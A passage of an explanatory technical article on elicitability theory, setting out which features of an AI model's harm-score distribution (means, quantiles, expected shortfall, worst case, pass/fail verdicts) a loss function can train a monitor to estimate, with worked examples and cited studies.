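# Which features of an AI's behavior distribution a loss function can train

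## Behavior distributions, expected losses and what it means to train a feature

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make an average penalty, called the loss, as small as possible. Safety researchers would like to use the same procedure to control aspects of a model's behavior, such as how often it gives harmful answers, how bad those answers are on average, or how bad the worst one could be. For some of these quantities, a designer can write a loss whose average is lowest exactly at the right value, but for others no such loss exists. Elicitability theory, a body of results from statistics and economics, explains which quantities have such a loss. It grew out of the problem of scoring human forecasters so that an honest forecast earns the best expected score. The results carry over to machine learning because a scoring rule is a loss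 function with the sign reversed, as Frongillo and Waggoner point out in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*.

### Why a model has a distribution of outputs

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, while "greedy" decoding always takes the most probable token. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can produce different answers. The model's behavior distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities of all possible answers to it.

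A single answer to each prompt can miss most of a model's behavior distribution. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without the trick wordings ("jailbreaks") people use to get past refusals. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B went from the same 1.6% to 63.9%, and Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. The models did not change between the two measurements, so the rare harmful answers were already in their distributions. A deployed model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, gives about one harmful answer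 daily.

A behavior distribution can also cover many prompts, provided we specify how often each one comes up. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study only distributions of this kind in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They use greedy decoding, which gives each prompt exactly one answer, so all the randomness comes from a fixed procedure that generates prompts. Their estimates of how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers varied substantially with both the prompt distribution and the model. So "the probability that this model misbehaves" has no definite value until we specify both the population of prompts and the way of scoring an answer. Eshra and colleagues present their figures as controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

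### Harm scores, features and two example models

Text is hard to average, so the next step is to give each output a harm score, a number that is higher when the output is worse. The score may be a token count, which Eshra and colleagues use for runaway length. It may also come from a judge, usually another model trained to grade answers. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Scoring turns a distribution over texts into a distribution over numbers.

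A feature is any quantity computed from a whole distribution. (Statisticians say "functional" or "property".) The mean is a feature, and so is the highest score the model can produce at all. Two invented models will serve as the running example:

- Model A has harm 0 with probability 0.98, harm 1 with probability 0.019 and harm 1000 with probability 0.001.
- Model B always has harm 1.019.

Model A's outputs are nearly always harmless, occasionally mildly bad, and catastrophic once in a thousand times. Model B's outputs are always slightly bad.

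| Feature of the harm score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.019 | 1.019 |
| Median (middle score) | 0 | 1.019 |
| Mode (most probable score) | 0 | 1.019 |
| 99% quantile (score that 99% of outputs do not exceed) | 1 | 1.019 |
| Expected shortfall of the worst 1% | 100.9 | 1.019 |
| Worst case | 1000 | 1.019 |

The expected shortfall is the average score of the worst 1% of outputs. In Model A, these are the catastrophes, which make up 0.1% of all outputs, and another 0.9% with harm 1, so the average is (0.001 × 1000 + 0.009 × 1) / 0.01 = 100.9.

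The median, the mode and the 99% quantile all rank Model A as safer than Model B. Expected shortfall and the worst case rank Model B as safer, by factors of about 100 and 1,000 respectively. The mean does not distinguish the models, even though catastrophes account for 98% of Model A's mean and none of Model B's.

### Expected loss and the definition of elicitability

Suppose a monitor must report one number $r$ about a model's harm score, and the model then produces an output with score $y$. The loss $L(r,y)$ is the penalty for that pair. The expected loss of a report is its average penalty over outputs drawn from the model's behavior distribution, and training on a large sample of outputs approximately minimizes this average.

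Squared loss, $L(r,y)=(r-y)^2$, leads to the mean. Write $\mu$ for the mean of $Y$, the random harm score. Expanding the square gives

$$E[(r-Y)^2]=(r-\mu)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The variance does not depend on the report, so the expected loss has a single minimum, at $r=\mu$. For Model A, the expected loss is 1000.02 for a report of 0 and 998.98 for the correct report of 1.019, a difference of about one part in a thousand.

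The median minimizes the expected absolute loss, where $L(r,y)=|r-y|$. Raising $r$ by a small step increases the loss by that step for every outcome below $r$ and decreases it by the same amount for every outcome above. The expected loss falls as long as more than half of the outcomes lie above $r$, and rises once more than half lie below. For Model A, reporting 0 gives an expected loss of 1.019, and reporting the true mean gives 1.998.

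A monitor trained to perfection with absolute loss will thus report 0 for Model A and 1.019 for Model B, while one trained to perfection with squared loss will report 1.019 for both. Neither monitor is mistaken; they have learned different features because they were trained with different losses.

The general definition, in the form that Frongillo and Kash (2015) give in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, runs as follows. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a class of distributions, and let $\Gamma(p)$ be the value of a feature $\Gamma$ at the distribution $p$. A loss $L$ elicits $\Gamma$ if

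$$\{\Gamma(p)\}=\arg\min_r\,E_{Y\sim p}[L(r,Y)]\quad\text{for every } p\in\mathcal{P}.$$

A loss elicits a feature if, for every distribution in the class, the feature's true value is the only report that minimizes the expected loss. A feature is elicitable relative to the class if some loss elicits it.

If the definition omitted "one and only", a constant loss would elicit everything, since all reports would tie for the minimum. Without "every distribution", the worst case would be easy to elicit. For example, the loss $(r-1000)^2$ ignores the data, but its minimum is exactly the worst case of Model A. The minimum is the same for Model B, where it is wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand. A loss is useful only if its designer can choose it before knowing the distribution.

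Whether a loss elicits a feature also depends on the class of distributions. Squared loss elicits the mean among distributions with finite variance, as Gneiting (2011) notes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. If the variance is infinite, the expected squared loss is infinite for every report, so it can't single out the mean. A different loss, such as the one Ziegel (2025) gives in the lectures *Point predictions and elicitability*, elicits the mean for every distribution whose mean is finite. This problem doesn't arise for a harm score with a fixed upper limit. The median may not be unique. If half of the outputs score 0 and half score 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median, and all of them give the same expected absolute loss. In such cases, the definition requires the set of minimizers to be exactly the set of medians.

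Squared loss has many relatives that also elicit the mean. Take any strictly convex function $\phi$ (one that curves upward everywhere) and set

$$L(r,y)=\phi(y)-\phi(r)-\phi'(r)(y-r).$$

Choosing $\phi(y)=y^2$ gives squared loss. The other losses in this family also have the mean as their minimizer, because the expected loss of reporting $r$ exceeds that of reporting $\mu$ by $\phi(\mu)-\phi(r)-\phi'(r)(\mu-r)$. This is the height of the curve at $\mu$ above its tangent line at $r$, which is positive unless $r=\mu$. Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that, under mild smoothness conditions, only losses of this form have the mean as their minimizer. They differ in how much they penalize each wrong report.

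Gneiting shows with a simulation that when the loss isn't matched to a feature, the choice of loss can change which forecaster ranks best. He generated 100,000 values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters: a statistician who knew the process and always reported the true mean, an optimist who always said 5, and a pessimist who always said 0.05. Under squared error the statistician won with 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, because the median minimizes expected absolute error and the median of such a skewed distribution is less than half its mean. When Gneiting divided the error by the forecast, the optimist won. Ziegel notes that asking for someone's "best" prediction of a number is usually not a well-defined task unless the request specifies a loss or a feature. Harm scores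 are at least as skewed as asset prices, so the same problem arises with them.

The theory of elicitable features predates machine learning's interest in it. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier introduced the squared penalty for probability forecasts in 1950, seeking a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest, and John McCarthy stated the general requirement in 1956. Savage's 1971 paper settled the case of the mean. In unpublished work from 1985, Kent Osband considered arbitrary features and showed that if two distributions share a value of an elicitable feature, any mixture of them must share it too. A shorter paper, Osband and Reichelstein's *Information-eliciting compensation schemes* (1985), was published that year. The word "elicitable" comes from Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008),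 in *Eliciting properties of probability distributions*. Gneiting's 2011 review brought the subject to forecasters and, by showing that expected shortfall is not elicitable, to bank regulators. Within machine learning, Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014), in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, extended the characterization of elicitable features to a general setting.

### Predicting, imitating and moving a policy

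AI developers use losses for three different jobs, and the definition above fits only one of them as it stands.

Suppose a monitor reads a prompt and predicts, as a number $r$, some feature of how a model will behave on it. Training changes $r$ but not the model's behavior distribution $p$, as in the definition. Frongillo and Waggoner explain that in such problems, if the family of predictors contains the right one, the correctness of training depends on whether the loss elicits the wanted feature of the outcomes at each input. The monitor does not need to observe the quantity it is learning. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitability*, imagine a regulator who wants a drug company's honest estimate of how often a drug works but can test only one patient. Let $x$ be 1 if the drug works on that patient and 0 if it fails, and pay the company $1-(r-x)^2$ for a report of $r$. The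 company maximizes its expected payment by reporting its true estimate of the mean. In the same way, a monitor that sees one output per prompt, marked harmful or harmless, can learn the probability of harm. A model can also report on its own behavior. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) considers a question-answering system that reports its most likely answer and its confidence, and uses a loss that penalizes both wrong answers and badly judged confidence.

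In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of human text. Here the report is an entire distribution $q$, and the usual loss is the logarithmic one, $-\log q(y)$, which is large when the model gave low probability to the text that actually appeared. This loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when $q$ is the true distribution. Minimizing it is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. In terms of features, *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate $\Gamma$-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) states that cross-entropy, the machine learning name for this loss, elicits the distribution itself. A perfect copy of Model A's behavior would have every feature in the table, including the catastrophes, because imitation does not make behavior safer than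 the data. A trained network is only an approximate copy, and showing which features it keeps requires a separate argument.

In reinforcement learning, the model, called a policy, generates outputs, each output receives a reward or a harm score, and the training algorithm makes the better outputs more likely. Training therefore changes the distribution of outcomes, and the model makes no report to compare with an outcome. The theorem that squared loss elicits the mean doesn't apply here, because it concerns a number reported about a fixed distribution. If the objective is average harm, it doesn't distinguish between Models A and B, which both score 1.019.

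The distinction is easy to miss when a loss normally used to train forecasters is applied to the model being forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a method of fine-tuning, which means further training a model that already works. Its loss sums the squared errors in forecasts of the model's tail risk and adds a term that preserves the model's main behavior. Fine-tuning reduces the forecast errors by changing the model to fit the forecasts, whereas training a forecaster would reduce them by improving the forecasts.

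### Ideal minimizers and imperfect judges

Elicitability describes the exact minimum of an expected loss. Reaching that minimum would take unlimited data, a family of models that contains the right answer, and an optimizer that finds it. Training falls short on all three, so the choice among losses with the same ideal minimum matters. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that different proper scoring rules push estimates in different directions in finite samples, and that they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Finite samples can also cause large errors. In the running example, if a monitor trains on 1,000 outputs of Model A, there is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't include the score of 1000. Squared loss will then lead the monitor to a mean of about 0.019, which is too low by a factor of more than fifty. A negative result is more robust than a positive one,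 because if no loss has the wanted feature as its minimizer even under ideal conditions, more data will not produce such a loss.

The other limit is that a loss takes the judge's score as its input, not the harm itself, so training builds the judge's errors into the result. Angell and colleagues define a query's risk as the probability that their judge labels the output harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that independently flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having produced harm, even if every answer were harmless. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that their judge wrongly flags answers much less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but it does not show how many of the flagged requests actually produced harm.

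Errors in a judge's scale are harder to notice. A judge whose highest grade is 1 would have to give Model A's catastrophes a 1, the same as its minor lapses. Model A's mean judged harm would drop from 1.019 to 0.02, and squared loss would correctly elicit that lower mean. Model B, graded 1 every time, would look fifty times as harmful as Model A.

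## The test a feature must pass to be the minimizer of an expected loss

We can show that a feature is elicitable by finding one loss that works. Showing that a feature is not elicitable is harder because we have to rule out every possible loss. Osband's 1985 condition covers all losses at once by considering mixtures of distributions. For example, if a company sends a fraction λ of its queries to one model and the rest to another, a monitor that can't tell which model produced each output sees samples from a mixture of the two behavior distributions.

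### Why a mixture must keep a shared value

Let $p$ and $q$ be two distributions and let $m=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q$ be a mixture of them, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. For any fixed report $r$,

$$E_{m}[L(r,Y)]=\lambda\,E_{p}[L(r,Y)]+(1-\lambda)\,E_{q}[L(r,Y)].$$

Expected loss is linear in the distribution. The monitor fixes its report before the output is drawn, so the expected loss is the average of each source's expected loss, weighted by how often that source supplies the output.

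Suppose that $L$ elicits a feature $\Gamma$, and that $p$ and $q$ share the value $t$. Changing the report from $t$ to anything else increases both terms on the right, because $t$ is the only minimizer for $p$ and the only minimizer for $q$. So $t$ is also the only minimizer for $m$, and if $m$ belongs to the class then $\Gamma(m)=t$.

A level set is the set of all distributions that share a given value of a feature, and a set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The argument therefore shows that an elicitable feature has convex level sets. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, gives the version that allows ties, in which a value that is among the best reports for two distributions is also among the best for any mixture of them.

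The mean passes this test. Models A and B both have mean harm 1.019, and so does any service that alternates between them. Variance fails it. A model that always scores 0 and a model that always scores 1 both have variance 0, but their even mixture is a fair coin flip, with variance 0.25. If a loss elicited the variance, a report of 0 would have to beat a report of 0.25 on each of the constant models:

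$$L(0,0)<L(0.25,0)\quad\text{and}\quad L(0,1)<L(0.25,1).$$

Averaging the two inequalities shows that 0 also beats 0.25 on the coin flip, where 0.25 is the right answer.

The same thing happens whenever two distributions have equal variance $v$ and different means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The variance of their mixture is $v+\lambda(1-\lambda)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$, which is larger than $v$. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) concludes that the variance is not elicitable relative to any class containing two such distributions and a mixture of them. If every distribution in the class has the same known mean $\mu$, the extra term disappears and the loss $(r-(y-\mu)^2)^2$ elicits the variance. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, call this conditional elicitability. So the obstacle is that a monitor reporting only the variance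 cannot also report the mean.

Researchers still use the convex level sets condition to rule out new candidates. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) studies quantiles whose level varies with the score. It gives a loss that elicits them on a restricted class of distributions, and uses the condition to show that some of them have no such loss on the class of all distributions.

### Features that jump between two values

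Convex level sets are necessary for elicitability but not sufficient. The lower median, for example, is the smallest score that at least half of the outputs do not exceed, so it is a single number even when the ordinary median is not unique. Its level sets are convex. If $t$ is the lower median of two distributions, then in each of them at least half of the outputs score $t$ or less, and fewer than half score at or below any smaller number. Both statements are also true of any mixture of the two, so $t$ is the mixture's lower median as well. But Wang and Ziegel (2014) observe in *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* that no loss elicits the lower median on a class that includes two-point distributions.

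A theorem of Brehmer and Strokorb covers this case. Suppose that $p_0$ and $p_1$ have different feature values, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and that every mixture of them has either the value $x_0$ or the value $x_1$. Then no loss elicits the feature. To prove it, assume that some loss $L$ does, write $p_\lambda=\lambda p_1+(1-\lambda)p_0$, and look at the difference in expected loss between the two reports:

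$$D(\lambda)=E_{p_\lambda}[L(x_0,Y)]-E_{p_\lambda}[L(x_1,Y)].$$

$D$ is linear in λ. It is negative at λ = 0, where $x_0$ is the only best report, and positive at λ = 1, where $x_1$ is, so it is zero at some λ in between. The two reports tie at that mixture. But by assumption, the feature's value there is either $x_0$ or $x_1$ and is the only minimizer, which contradicts the tie.

If an elicitable feature has different values for two models, it must take at least one other value on some mixture of them. Suppose we mix a model that always scores 0 with one that always scores 1, and let λ be the weight on the second. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mean takes every value in between. The lower median fails the test because it stays at 0 up to λ = 1/2 and then jumps to 1. The full set of medians passes because 0 and 1 are both medians at λ = 1/2, so a tie between them is correct. *Scoring Interval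 Forecasts* (2020) extends the theorem to features with ties. Roughly, a feature fails if exactly one of the two end values is correct at every mixture.

The worst case fails in the same way as the lower median, because the worst case of a mixture is always the larger of the worst cases of the two distributions being mixed. The mode of a continuous score also has convex level sets but is not elicitable, a result Frongillo and Waggoner credit to Heinrich (2014).

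### When convex level sets are enough

For features that vary smoothly, convex level sets turn out to be sufficient as well. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham proved a version of this for finite sets of outcomes in 2008, and Lambert extended it to continuous densities in 2012. Steinwart and colleagues found an error in the 2012 proof that they could not repair, so they proved a more general theorem by a different route. Their class contains all distributions with a bounded density relative to some fixed finite measure. When a judge gives one of five grades, every distribution over the grades meets that requirement. The feature must be a single real number and satisfy two conditions:

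- It is continuous, so that a small change in the probabilities produces only a small change in the value.
- It is nowhere locally constant. Arbitrarily close to any distribution (unless its value is at the edge of the feature's range), there are distributions with a lower value and distributions with a higher one.

Under these conditions, a feature is elicitable exactly when its level sets are convex.

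The proof shows where the loss comes from. Fix a number $t$. The distributions whose feature value is below $t$ form a convex set, and so do those whose value is above $t$. A flat surface separates the two sets, and a flat surface in the space of distributions is an equation about an expected value. This gives a function $V(t,y)$ whose expectation is positive when $t$ is too high, negative when $t$ is too low and zero when $t$ is right. Integrating it gives a loss,

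$$L(r,y)=\int_{t_0}^{r}V(t,y)\,dt,$$

where the starting point $t_0$ is arbitrary. The expected loss falls while the report is too low and rises once it is too high. For the mean, $V(t,y)=t-y$, and integrating gives half the squared loss plus a term that does not involve $r$. For the median, $V$ is 1/2 when $y$ is below $t$ and −1/2 when it is above, which leads to half the absolute loss.

A loss built this way has a property that helps in training: if two reports err on the same side, the one further from the truth always has the higher expected loss. There are no false minima for an optimizer to settle in. Finocchiaro and Frongillo (2018), in *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Properties*, show that for such features, when the set of outcomes is finite, the loss can also be convex in the report. (It generally won't be convex in the parameters of a neural network, so this doesn't make training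 a network easy.)

All of the above applies to features that are a single number. For features that consist of several numbers, Frongillo and Kash (2015) show in *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* that having convex level sets is not always enough to make a feature the minimizer of an expected loss.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many safety decisions need a verdict with only two values, such as whether a model is safe to release. Under the strict definition, such a verdict is not elicitable if some models pass and others fail. Every mixture of a passing model and a failing model either passes or fails, so the verdict never takes a value in between. Brehmer and Strokorb state the general result that, on a convex class of distributions, a feature with finitely many possible values is not elicitable unless it is constant.

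We can avoid this problem by allowing ties, so that both answers count as correct for a model exactly on the borderline. A loss for a verdict assigns two penalties to each output $y$, one for answering "safe" and one for answering "unsafe". Let $d(y)$ be the first penalty minus the second. "Safe" has the lower expected loss when $E[d(Y)]$ is negative, "unsafe" does when it is positive, and the answers tie when it is zero. Any loss for a verdict therefore elicits the answer to "is $E[d(Y)]$ below zero?"

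Conversely, for any score $g$ and threshold $c$, suppose the penalty is $g(y)$ for answering "safe" and $c$ for answering "unsafe". The best answer is "safe" when $E[g(Y)]$ is below $c$. So a verdict is elicitable exactly when it amounts to a threshold on some expected value. Lambert and Shoham (2009) study the more general problem of multiple-choice questions about uncertain events and give necessary and sufficient conditions for payments that induce truthful answers.

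The question "Is the harm rate above 1%?" passes the test. One suitable loss gives "yes" a fixed penalty of 0.01, and gives "no" a penalty of 1 if the sampled output is harmful and 0 otherwise. The expected penalty for "no" equals the harm rate, so "yes" has the lower expected penalty exactly when the harm rate exceeds 1%. "Is the 99% quantile above 1?" also passes, because it is the same question as "Do more than 1% of outputs score above 1?"

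The question "Can the model ever do X?" fails this test. If the correct answer always minimized some expected loss, then for a model that never does X, "never" would have a strictly lower expected loss than "possible". If we mix in a fraction ε of a model that does X, the correct answer becomes "possible" for any ε above zero. But the expected losses change only in proportion to ε, so for small enough ε the wrong answer, "never", still has the lower expected loss.

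Raising the penalty for a wrong "never" doesn't make the loss test whether X is possible. Suppose "possible" always gets a loss of 1, and "never" gets a loss of a million if X occurs and zero otherwise. Then "possible" has the lower expected loss exactly when the probability of X is above one in a million. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but never to zero. Giving "possible" a loss of zero does put the threshold at zero, but then the two answers tie on a model that can't do X, and a monitor that answers "possible" about every model gets a perfect score.

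Safety criteria that combine several limits can also fail this test. Suppose a model is acceptable if its harm rate is at most 1% and its mean harm is at most 1. One model has harm 1 in 1.5% of its outputs, so it exceeds the first limit. Another has harm 1,500 in 0.1% of its outputs, so its mean harm is 1.5 and it exceeds the second. Their even mixture has a harm rate of 0.8% and a mean harm of about 0.76, both within the limits. Because two unacceptable models can have an acceptable mixture, no loss elicits the combined verdict. A monitor can still check each limit separately, with a rule applied afterwards to combine the results.

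### How few risk measures survive

Banks and insurers have long summarized a distribution of losses in one number, called a risk measure. Risk measures can also be applied to harm scores, where higher numbers are again worse. Researchers in finance usually start with axioms that a reasonable risk measure should satisfy. Very few risk measures satisfy these axioms and are also elicitable.

Kou and Peng (2016), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, take their axioms from decision theory. Most of them are mild. For example, a loss that is never smaller must not receive a lower number, and the number may depend only on the distribution. The demanding axiom concerns losses that rise and fall together, so that none of them hedges another (the technical word is "comonotonic"). If $X$ is less risky than $Y$, then blending each of them in the same proportion with a third loss $Z$ must preserve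 the order, provided that all three rise and fall together. For harm scores that are never negative, every measure satisfying the axioms has the form, up to a constant factor,

$$\rho(Y)=\int_0^\infty h\big(P(Y>x)\big)\,dx,$$

where $h$ is an increasing function with $h(0)=0$ and $h(1)=1$. The function $h$ distorts the probability of exceeding each score before the integral adds them up. Choosing $h(u)=u$ gives the mean. An $h$ that jumps from 0 to 1 at $u=0.01$ gives the 99% quantile, and one that climbs in a straight line to 1 at $u=0.01$ and stays there gives the expected shortfall of the worst 1%. Kou and Peng prove that of all these measures, only the mean and the quantiles are elicitable.

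Wang and Ziegel found a shorter proof, which starts from convex level sets. Take a model that has a score above 1 with probability $u$ and a score below 1 otherwise, with the two scores chosen so that $\rho=1$. A model that always scores 1 also has $\rho=1$, so every mixture of the two must have it too. If λ is the weight on the first model, this requires

$$h(u)=h(u)\,h\big(1-\lambda(1-u)\big)+\big(1-h(u)\big)\,h(\lambda u)$$

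for all $u$ and λ. The only solutions are $h(u)=u$ and functions that jump from 0 to 1 at a single point. Wang and Ziegel trace the conflict to two ways of combining risks. The comonotonic axiom restricts what may happen when we add two scores together, while elicitability restricts what may happen when we draw from one of two models at random.

Whether the worst case counts as elicitable depends on a detail of the definition that matters for safety. In the 2014 preprint of their paper, Kou and Peng count a measure as elicitable if it is the smallest minimizer of an expected loss, which includes the worst case as the "100% quantile". The corresponding loss penalizes only outputs that score above the reported value, so every upper bound on the scores minimizes it, however high, and nothing in ordinary training would select the smallest.

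A different set of axioms defines a "coherent" risk measure. *Expectile Quadrangle and Applications* (2023) states them for losses, where higher numbers are worse, as with harm scores. If one loss is always at least as large as another, its risk must be at least as large as the other's. Adding a constant to a loss must add the same constant to its risk, and multiplying a loss by a positive factor must multiply its risk by that factor. The risk of a sum of losses must not exceed the sum of their risks (subadditivity).

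Quantiles are not subadditive, meaning that the quantile of a sum can exceed the sum of the quantiles. Suppose two independent systems each cause harm of 1000 with probability 0.8% and no harm otherwise. Each system's harm has a 99% quantile of 0. The probability that at least one causes harm is about 1.6%, so the 99% quantile of the total harm is 1000.

Expectiles satisfy all four conditions and are elicitable. An expectile is a lopsided mean. For a level τ between 0 and 1, it is the minimizer of squared loss with weight τ on outcomes above the report and weight 1 − τ on outcomes below it. Equivalently, it is the number $r$ at which

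$$\tau\,E[\max(Y-r,0)]=(1-\tau)\,E[\max(r-Y,0)].$$

At τ = 1/2 the two weights are equal, so the expectile is the mean. At τ = 0.99, the loss penalizes underestimating an outcome 99 times as heavily as overestimating it by the same amount. Model A's expectile is 8.9 at τ = 0.9 and 90.2 at τ = 0.99, while Model B's is 1.019 for every τ. If Model A's catastrophes scored 2000 instead of 1000, its 0.99 expectile would double to about 180, but its 99% quantile would still be 1. However, an expectile is harder to explain than a quantile, which directly gives the share of outputs above it.

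Ziegel showed that the only elicitable risk measures among the coherent ones that depend only on the distribution of losses are expectiles with τ of at least 1/2. According to Wang and Ziegel, Bellini and Bignozzi reached a closely related result using a slightly stronger definition of elicitability, and Steinwart and colleagues later proved a version under weaker assumptions than theirs. The mean is the only one of these expectiles on Kou and Peng's list because, as *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) reports, those with τ above 1/2 are not additive for losses that rise and fall together.

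How much these short lists should worry AI developers depends on what the harm score measures. If it counts dollars or injuries, adding scores makes sense, and so do the axioms. If it is a judge's grade, two answers graded 0.5 need not be as bad as one graded 1, and subadditivity has no clear meaning. Elicitability requires none of the axioms. The expected value of any fixed function of the score is elicitable as long as the relevant averages are finite. For instance, the loss $(r-y^2)^2$ elicits the mean squared harm, which is 1000.02 for Model A and 1.04 for Model B. A developer who gives up the axioms can therefore train a monitor on a feature that weighs catastrophes heavily, though that feature has to be an average of some kind.

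In the table, "later" marks results whose proofs come in later sections.

| Feature or verdict | Convex level sets? | Elicitable? | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Squared loss |
| Median, with ties | Yes | Yes | Absolute loss |
| Other quantiles, with ties | Yes | Yes | Later |
| Lower median | Yes | No | Jumps between two values |
| Expectile | Yes | Yes | Lopsided squared loss |
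| Variance | No | No | Two constant models |
| Expected shortfall | No | No | Later |
| Worst case | Yes | No | Jumps between two values; more later |
| Mode of a continuous score | Yes | No | Later |
| "Is the harm rate above 1%?", with ties | Yes | Yes | Threshold on an expected value |
| "Can the model ever do X?" | Yes | No | Mixing in a tiny fraction ε |
| "Are the harm rate and the mean both within limits?" | No | No | Two unacceptable models |

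## Harm rates, high quantiles and the average of the worst outputs

Three features describe the bad end of a behavior distribution, short of its worst case: the harm rate (the share of outputs above a fixed level of harm), a high quantile (here, the level that only the worst 1% of outputs exceed), and expected shortfall (the average score of those worst outputs). The harm rate and the quantile each have a loss that elicits them. No loss elicits expected shortfall alone, but a monitor that reports it together with the quantile can learn both.

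### Harm rates

The harm rate $P(Y>c)$ is the probability that an output's score $Y$ is above a threshold $c$ chosen before training. If $Z$ is 1 when $Y>c$ and 0 otherwise, the harm rate is the mean of $Z$, so the squared loss $(r-z)^2$ elicits it. In Model A, 2% of outputs score above 0.5 and 0.1% score above 500. In Model B, 100% score above 0.5 and 0% score above 500, so which model looks safer depends on the threshold.

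Log loss, which is $-\ln r$ for a harmful output and $-\ln(1-r)$ for a harmless one, also elicits the harm rate, but it penalizes errors about rare events far more heavily than squared loss does. Suppose Model A's catastrophe rate is 0.1% and a monitor reports 0.01%. The monitor's expected squared loss is then 0.08% above the minimum, and its expected log loss is 18% above. If the monitor reports zero, its expected squared loss is still only 0.1% above the minimum, but its expected log loss is infinite.

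A monitor can learn rates at several thresholds at once by adding up the losses. If the score has only $n$ possible values, $n-1$ rates determine the whole distribution, as Frongillo and Kash point out. For a judge with five grades, four rates therefore determine every feature of the distribution, including expected shortfall. In general, no finite list of rates determines the distribution of a score in dollars or injuries.

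### High quantiles and the pinball loss

For a harm rate we fix the threshold and ask what share of outputs lies above it. For a quantile we fix the share and ask for the threshold. The loss for the quantile at level $\alpha$ is the pinball loss:

$$L_\alpha(v,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-v) & \text{if } y>v,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(v-y) & \text{if } y\le v.\end{cases}$$

At $\alpha=1/2$, the pinball loss is half the absolute loss, which elicits the median. At $\alpha=0.99$, a report one point too low incurs 99 times the loss of a report one point too high.

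The argument for the median carries over, except that the loss now rises at rate $1-\alpha$ for outputs at or below $v$ and falls at rate $\alpha$ for outputs above it. If $F(v)$ is the share of outputs that score $v$ or less, the slope of the expected loss is

$$(1-\alpha)F(v)-\alpha\,(1-F(v))=F(v)-\alpha.$$

As $v$ increases, the expected loss falls while the share of outputs at or below $v$ is less than $\alpha$, and rises once the share exceeds $\alpha$. For Model A at the 99% level, the slope is −0.01 between 0 and 1, and 0.009 between 1 and 1000. The expected loss is 1.0088 for a report of 0, 0.9988 for a report of 1, and 1.0078 for a report of 2.

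Like the median, a quantile may not be unique, and the range of correct answers can be wide. In Model A, exactly 99.9% of outputs score 1 or less, so every number from 1 to 1000 is a 99.9% quantile. A monitor trained at that level could return any of them.

The pinball loss needs a finite mean, much as squared loss needs a finite variance. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that elicits quantiles for every distribution on the real line by applying a bounded, strictly increasing function to both the report and the score before comparing them.

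Now suppose that Model A's catastrophes have harm one million instead of 1000. The 99% quantile is still 1, because it depends on how many outputs lie above it, not on how far above it they are. The change adds the same amount (about 989) to the expected pinball loss for every report up to 1000, so the same report still minimizes the loss.

Some statisticians count this as an advantage. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) reports that several authors prefer quantiles to expected shortfall because quantiles are more robust, while others doubt that the classical notions of robustness suit risk measurement. Both views have some merit for harm scores. A quantile is less sensitive to a judge that ranks outputs correctly but exaggerates the worst ones. But a developer can't learn from Model A's 99% quantile how bad the catastrophes are.

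### Why expected shortfall fails alone

Expected shortfall at level $\alpha$ is the average of all the quantiles above that level:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_u\,du,$$

where $q_u$ is the quantile at level $u$. For a continuous score, this equals the average of the outputs that score at or above the $\alpha$ quantile. When many outputs share one score, the two can differ. In Model A, 2% of outputs score at or above the 99% quantile of 1, and they average 50.95. The outputs strictly above it average 1000. Neither equals the expected shortfall of 100.9, because the worst 1% includes only some of the outputs that score 1.

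| Feature of Model A | Catastrophe scores 1000 | Catastrophe scores 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm above 500 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 1.019 | 1,000.019 |
| Expected shortfall of the worst 1% | 100.9 | 100,000.9 |

Expected shortfall fails the test of convex level sets, and the worst half of outputs is enough to show it. Take one model that always scores 1, and another that scores 0 with probability 0.75 and 2 with probability 0.25. The worst half of the first model's outputs averages 1. In the other model, the worst half consists of equal parts of 2s and 0s, so it also averages 1. Their even mixture scores 2 with probability 0.125, 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Its worst half averages

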